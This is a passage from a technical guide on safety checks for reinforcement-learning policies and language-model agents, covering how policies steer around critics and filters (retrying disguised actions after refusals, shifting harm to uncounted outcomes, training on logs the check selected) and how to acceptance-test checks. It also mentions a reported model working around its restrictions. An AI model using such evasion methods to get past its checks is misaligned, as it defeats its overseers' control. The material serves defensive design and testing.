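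The earlier 43% chance of getting at least one of three versions of a dangerous action past a scorer assumed a constant miss rate of 17%. If each refusal made the next version harder to recognise, so that the miss rates were 17%, 30% and 45%, the probability would be $1 - 0.83 \times 0.70 \times 0.55 = 68\%$. A clear refusal can also lead the agent to drop the plan. OpenAI reported in 2026 that an internal model built for very long tasks sometimes worked around its restrictions.

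The program's choice of what to record in the history matters for much the same reason as in Langlois and Everitt's model. An in-context learner produced by algorithm distillation learns from its history much as the algorithm it imitates learns from training data. It has little evidence that a check exists if the history contains only executed actions, but it can learn about the check like any other feature of the task if the history contains proposals and refusals. Whether it then ignores interventions or avoids them probably depends on which algorithm produced its training histories.

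Hiding the check from a language-model agent isn't practical, because an agent that asks to move some files and sees no refusal will assume that they moved, and may then delete the originals. The operator can instead return a short refusal without the score or the detailed reason. This gives the agent less information for disguising an action, but also less for finding a safe alternative. To see which effect is larger, the operator can run the same tasks with and without reasons, and have people judge the proposals that pass the check after a refusal.

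### Cost that moves elsewhere

A check can also shift harm even when the policy doesn't learn or make repeated attempts. Suppose a frozen courier policy drives fast on 60% of trips, drives slowly on 30% and takes a shortcut along the pavement on 10%. The critic predicts only vehicle collisions, so it gives the shortcut a cost of 0. If the check blocks the fast route and scales up the other two probabilities to sum to 1, the courier drives slowly on 75% of trips and uses the pavement on 25%.

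The counted cost falls from 0.18 per trip to 0, but whether total harm falls depends on how much harm each pavement trip does. If that harm is 0.5, the total falls from 0.23 to 0.125, so the check still helps. If it is 2, the total rises from 0.38 to 0.50, though the records look just as good.

FAITH includes a deliberate example, a humanoid robot whose harm function measures only how far any part of it enters a zone that represents a person. When pushed hard, the robot lets itself fall away from the zone. It stayed out of the zone in 85.5% of episodes, against 84.5% for the best version of an older type of filter, but its task return was 80, against about 116 for the older filter. Zhang and colleagues wanted this behaviour and added a separate penalty for contact with the head and hands to the task reward. However, the safety rate counts a fall as safe, and the evaluation excludes the force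 of impacts and injuries to people. An operator who also had to pay for broken robots might prefer the older filter.

### Design responses and their limits

#### Keep the check out of the training signal

If the check never affects training, training can't teach a policy to get past it. Leaving the check's verdicts out of the reward isn't enough to ensure this, because the verdicts also affect which plans appear as completed in deployment logs. Suppose an agent produces two kinds of dangerous plan equally often, and the check stops 95% of one kind and 20% of the other. If a developer trains the next version on completed tasks, the kind the check usually misses will make up $80/85 = 94\%$ of the dangerous plans it learns from.

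The drawback of training without the filter is that the policy doesn't adapt to it. When Zhang and colleagues trained this way in a simulated driving task, the return under the filter was 9.0 instead of 19.2. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that a constantly active filter can also pull behaviour far from what the designer intended. It proposes alternating ordinary imitation with steps that train the policy towards the filter's corrected actions, on a fixed dataset. The policy then inherits some of the filter's mistakes, but it can't search for new ones by trial and error.

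#### Limit the number of candidates

In the example with 16 equally bad actions, cutting the number to four lowers the chance of a wrong pass from 94% to 50%. But if 20% of proposals are safe, four candidates include a safe one only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for 16, so the system uses its fallback action more often. A limit per step also doesn't limit the total, since four candidates at each of 50 steps give the critic 200 chances to be wrong.

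Another result from the FAITH experiments may reflect the same effect. Zhang and colleagues kept the same critic but replaced the filter network with a search that samples 1,025 actions whenever a proposal fails and takes the nearest one that passes. In the driving task, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 96.9%. A search over many actions can land on an isolated error in the critic, and a smooth correction is less likely to do so. They didn't test this explanation.

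#### Refresh the critic on current behaviour

After the Road Runner failure, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell from about one every 500 frames to one every 10,000, but they did not stop, and the team corrected the labels only after the agent had found the gap in the blocker.

Training should keep old data alongside the new. FAITH keeps earlier unsafe experience and sometimes runs its safest policy to collect examples of careful behaviour. Without those extra runs, the share of safe episodes in the task with two state variables fell from 100% to an average of 84%, with large differences between training runs.

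Refreshing also becomes more expensive as the agent improves, because people have to look through more harmless behaviour to find each failure. Saunders and colleagues estimate the labelling time as

$$\text{time per label} \times \text{observations per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}.$$

In Pong, the agent at first attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations. At 0.8 seconds per observation, collecting 120 examples took $0.8\text{ s} \times 166 \times 120$, or about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, it attempted one only about once every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days.

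#### Use checks that fail differently

Suppose an action must pass two critics whose errors are the same size but independent. The chance that at least one of the 16 bad actions gets through falls from 94% with one critic to 34% with both. If the critics make identical errors, it stays at 94%. Two critics trained on the same labels are likely to make errors that are closer to identical than independent, so the checks should differ in their inputs, labels or whole method.

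Oh and colleagues compared two such methods in simulated driving. One filter relied on a learned value function and allowed some violations during training. The other simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. This second filter had no violations in any of the five training runs for either task. It doesn't depend on a critic's estimates, but it can still fail if the simulator is wrong, and it needs a state that is known to be safe.

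Using several different checks loses much of its advantage if the policy trains under all of them, or if the agent can keep trying until a proposal passes them all. Training and retrying then tend to favor actions that every check misses. An operator can therefore keep one check out of training, candidate selection and the messages sent to the agent, and run it only on executed actions. If it flags a growing share of the actions that the other checks passed, the operator should suspect that the policy is steering around those checks.

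## Testing the assembled system before relying on it

Because a check's own log can't show whether the policy is steering around it, an operator has to test the policy, critic, counter and fallback together, using an outside count of costs. An acceptance test has six steps:

1. Write down the claim, for example that fewer than 1% of deployments will exceed a budget of 10, and the definition of cost behind it.
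2. Choose thresholds and margins on development trials, then freeze every part.
3. On new trials, run the base policy with the check off, with the check on, and with random interventions at the same rate.
4. Compare return, mean cost, violation rate and excess cost over enough trials to support the claim.
5. Repeat the runs under the changes that deployment may bring.
6. List the events that will require a retest.

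### Three runs of the same policy

Any check that often substitutes a cautious action will lower cost, even if its predictions are worthless. Substituting the cautious action at random times shows how much of the improvement comes from caution alone.

Suppose half of the frozen courier's fast trips are in snow, where 50% have an incident, and half are in dry weather, where 10% do. The check replaces every fast trip in snow with the slow route. The random control replaces the same number of fast trips, chosen by coin toss.

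| Run | Trips changed | Return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check off | 0% | 8.40 | 0.18 | 18% | 0.162 |
| Random interventions | 30% | 7.20 | 0.09 | 9% | 0.081 |
| Check on | 30% | 7.20 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.027 |

The random control meets the budget of 0.1 without predicting anything, so meeting the budget is no evidence that the critic works. The critic accounts for the further drop from 0.09 to 0.03.

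The control should match more than the check's average rate of intervention. Real interventions often come in bursts, which an operator can reproduce by replaying the timing from another episode. If the check adjusts actions instead of replacing them, the random adjustments should be equally large. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) uses two such controls for edits to a language model's activations. One matches the effect on behaviour and compares the side effects, and the other matches the size of the edit. For a multiplier, a natural control is a fixed value equal to the adaptive multiplier's average. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run this control for A-Lag.

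All the runs should use the same weights, tasks and starting states. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for twelve frozen cruise-control policies in simulation. An episode counted as safe if the car never collided and always kept the required distance from the car ahead. Without a filter, 1,001 of 2,400 episodes were safe. With the paper's adaptive filter, 2,262 were safe, and no previously safe episode became unsafe.

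The adaptive filter kept 622 of 720 episodes safe, while a fixed-margin filter that changed actions by almost the same amount kept 595 safe, so the adaptive filter's advantage didn't come simply from intervening more. But a standard barrier filter that allowed for eight possible vehicle models did better than either, with 2,375 safe episodes in the main test. An acceptance test should include a simple alternative like this one.

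A dangerous policy should run with its check off only in a simulator or an isolated copy of the system. The check can still record which actions it would block, without blocking them. The episode is the same as it would be with the check on until the first action the check would have blocked, and the operator can then see what that action leads to.

Another test is to tighten the threshold and check that the violation rate falls. In the drone experiments of *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), several ways of changing a policy after an alert failed this test over 500 flights per threshold, probably because the changed actions took the drone into situations unlike those used for calibration. Returning to earlier safe flight paths after an alert did bring the error rate close to the intended one.

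### Measures that belong together

A low violation rate can come from a policy that does nothing useful. In the grid world, Kwon and colleagues' version of the Constrained Decision Transformer went over budget in 10.8% of episodes, against 18.0% for A-Lag. But its return was 0.010, against A-Lag's 0.832, because it never learned to find the goal. The three cost measures can also give conflicting results, as they did for A-Lag in the Ant task.

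If a crash ends the episode, costs stop accumulating, so a policy that crashes early can have a low total cost. The operator should count any episode that ends in a crash as a violation, whatever its total cost.

Tests should count blocked attempts separately from violations that take effect. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which an agent based on Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82%, but violations took effect at a rate of only 41% because the environment blocked the rest. An operator who recorded only outcomes would not know how many violations the environment had prevented.

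### How many trials are enough

If each trial independently has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

So 300 trials without a violation bound the rate near 1% with 95% confidence, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. A test that allows a few violations needs more trials:

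| Violations allowed | Trials for a bound of 1% | Trials for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

A good system is more likely to pass the larger tests. If the true violation rate is 0.2%, the system passes the 300-trial test only 55% of the time but the 775-trial test 93% of the time. The operator has to choose the row beforehand, because adding trials after each violation until the system passes invalidates the confidence level.

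The trials used to choose a threshold can't also serve as the acceptance test. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an aggressive setting chosen because it looks safe tends to be riskier than estimated. Suppose an operator tries ten thresholds on 100 separate trials each, and all ten have a true violation rate of 2%. The chance that at least one shows no violations is 76%, and the operator would probably choose that one.

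A bound on the violation rate limits the average excess cost only if there is also a limit on how far one episode can overshoot. With a violation rate of 1% and overshoots of up to 1,000, the excess cost could still average 10 per episode.

### Counting deployments instead of episodes

The formula above assumes independent trials. Episodes of an agent that learns from its history aren't independent, because an early mistake stays in the context and can affect every later episode. The episodes also share a task and, in A-Lag, a multiplier.

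Suppose an in-context learner misreads its task in 10% of deployments and then goes over budget in all 50 episodes of that deployment, so its violation rate is 10%. An operator who runs six deployments collects 300 episodes, but the chance of seeing no violations is $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$. In that case, the operator would conclude that the rate is below 1%.

Each deployment, from one clearing of the history to the next, therefore counts as one observation. The simplest claim to test is about the share of deployments with any violation. To estimate a rate per episode, the operator can average over the episodes in each deployment and compute the error bars across deployments.

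The same caution applies to tasks. In the grid world, Kwon and colleagues tested each trained network on 32 tasks, with 15 deployments of 50 episodes per task, or 24,000 episodes in total. The episodes came from 480 deployments and only 32 tasks, so the researchers also calculated confidence intervals by resampling the tasks. Even if all 32 tasks had gone perfectly, up to 9% of similar tasks could cause trouble, at 95% confidence.

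For a language-model agent, a deployment ends only when nothing, including memory files and unfinished changes to shared systems, carries over to the next one. Several agents that share a budget count as one deployment.

### Shifts to test

#### New tasks

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured how constrained policies perform under new conditions. The researchers trained eight algorithms to manage blood sugar in simulation, using one virtual patient for each diabetes type and age group, and tested them on other patients. Training episodes lasted one day and tests lasted seven. The goals were to keep blood sugar in the target range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5.

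| Algorithm | Time in range: training patient | Time in range: new patients | Risk index: training patient | Risk index: new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both goals on the training patients. None met either goal on the new ones.

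The researchers then added a shield that predicts blood sugar for several candidate actions and makes the risky ones less likely. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, it raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 14 points to 93%. For those without pumps, it added 4.5 points but also made blood sugar more variable. The shield barely helped PCPO, because it can only reweight the actions the base policy proposes. It also gives emergency carbohydrates at very low readings regardless of its predictions, so comparing results with and without the shield doesn't isolate the value of the predictions.

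Testing the system at several distances from its training conditions shows how quickly safety declines. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the violation probability after a shift by $\alpha + L\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the original violation rate, $\delta$ is the size of the shift and $L$ is the sensitivity to the shift. The bound assumes that costs and dynamics change smoothly. Nobody knows $L$ in advance, and an estimate from small shifts may not hold for larger ones.

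#### New budgets

The operator should rerun the budget sweep with the check on, down to zero or the smallest budget allowed. The latent shield's violations, for example, occurred at budgets near zero. The operator should also find the lowest cost that any available policy can achieve, since no check can meet a budget below it.

#### Longer horizons

When Zhou and colleagues lengthened the episodes in their cruise-control tests from 100 to 500 steps, the share of safe episodes fell from 97.5% to 80% with the fixed-margin filter and from 66.7% to 7.5% with no filter. The rates at 250 steps were the same as at 500, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. A 100-step episode lasts 10 seconds, so it ends just as the car ahead starts to brake in one of the two scenarios. A test therefore has to last long enough to include the events that make the task dangerous, and for an agent with a limited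 context window it should include several compactions.

#### A stronger base policy under an unchanged critic

An operator may replace the base policy with a better one and keep the old critic. The nearest evidence on this case comes from language models that check other models' answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models both to solve problems with known solutions and to judge the answers. The judges caught a much smaller share of the mistakes made by stronger answering models. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on that share.

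*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one such judge went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the answering model improved. If the same happened to a safety check, a better agent could do more harm. For example, if 4% of the old agent's proposals were dangerous and 2% of the new agent's were, the share of all proposals that are dangerous and pass the check would rise from 1.3% to 1.7% at those detection rates. Wrong answers aren't the same as dangerous actions, so the operator has to measure the detection rate on the new agent's own proposals.

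#### Delayed or missing costs

In a simulator, the operator can delay the cost reports sent to the check, drop some of them, or cut them off completely, while a separate log records the true total. A system that treats a missing report as zero cost will fail this test. For example, if half of the courier's incidents go unreported, the imitator's recorded cost is 0.09 per trip instead of 0.18, which is below the budget of 0.1. A multiplier that starts at zero then tends to stay near zero, and the courier keeps exceeding the budget. A budget counter avoids this error if it keeps each action's reserved cost until a report arrives.

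### When to test again

A passed test applies only to the combination of parts that was tested. For example, Zhou and colleagues note in their cruise-control paper that a changed filter generally needs to be recalibrated. A provider can also update a rented model without the operator's knowledge, so operators have reason to rerun a small, fixed set of tests regularly.

A change of task requires a retest, even if the definition of safety stays the same. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) describes an agent whose safety violations jumped when it moved from a tap-turning task to a button-pressing one. They jumped again when the button task returned later in training, despite the agent's earlier experience with it. The agent was still learning, so a frozen policy might behave differently.

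### Checklist for a reviewer

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that a safety claim extends only as far as the cost function or rule behind it. A reviewer should therefore ask for the cost definition first, and then look for these items:

| Claim | Assumption it rests on | Measurement that would show the assumption broken | Events that require retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check lowers cost by choosing well | The critic ranks actions correctly | Random interventions at the same rate lower cost as much | New base policy, critic, threshold or fallback |
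| Fewer than 1% of deployments go over budget | Test deployments are independent and resemble real use | Violations cluster in a few tasks, or the rate in use exceeds the bound | New tasks, tools or budgets, or longer deployments |
| Every deployment stays within budget | Each cost arrives before the next action, and each action has a known maximum cost | The outside log or a human audit finds costs that the counter missed | New cost source, more agents sharing the budget, or a change to how the counter is stored |
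| Mean cost settles at the budget | The multiplier can still change what the policy does | The multiplier stays at its cap, or cost doesn't fall as it rises | New base policy, cost scale or mix of tasks |
| Actual cost stays below the pessimistic estimate | Calibration episodes resemble current ones | Actual cost exceeds the estimate more often than the permitted miss rate | Any change to the policy or the check |
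| The system never leaves the safe set | The sensors and the model of the dynamics are accurate | Errors in predicting the next state exceed the allowed margin | New hardware, load, software or surroundings |
| The policy isn't steering around the check | At least one audit stays outside training and action selection | That audit flags a growing share of the actions that passed | Training on logs from the checked system, or giving the agent more attempts |
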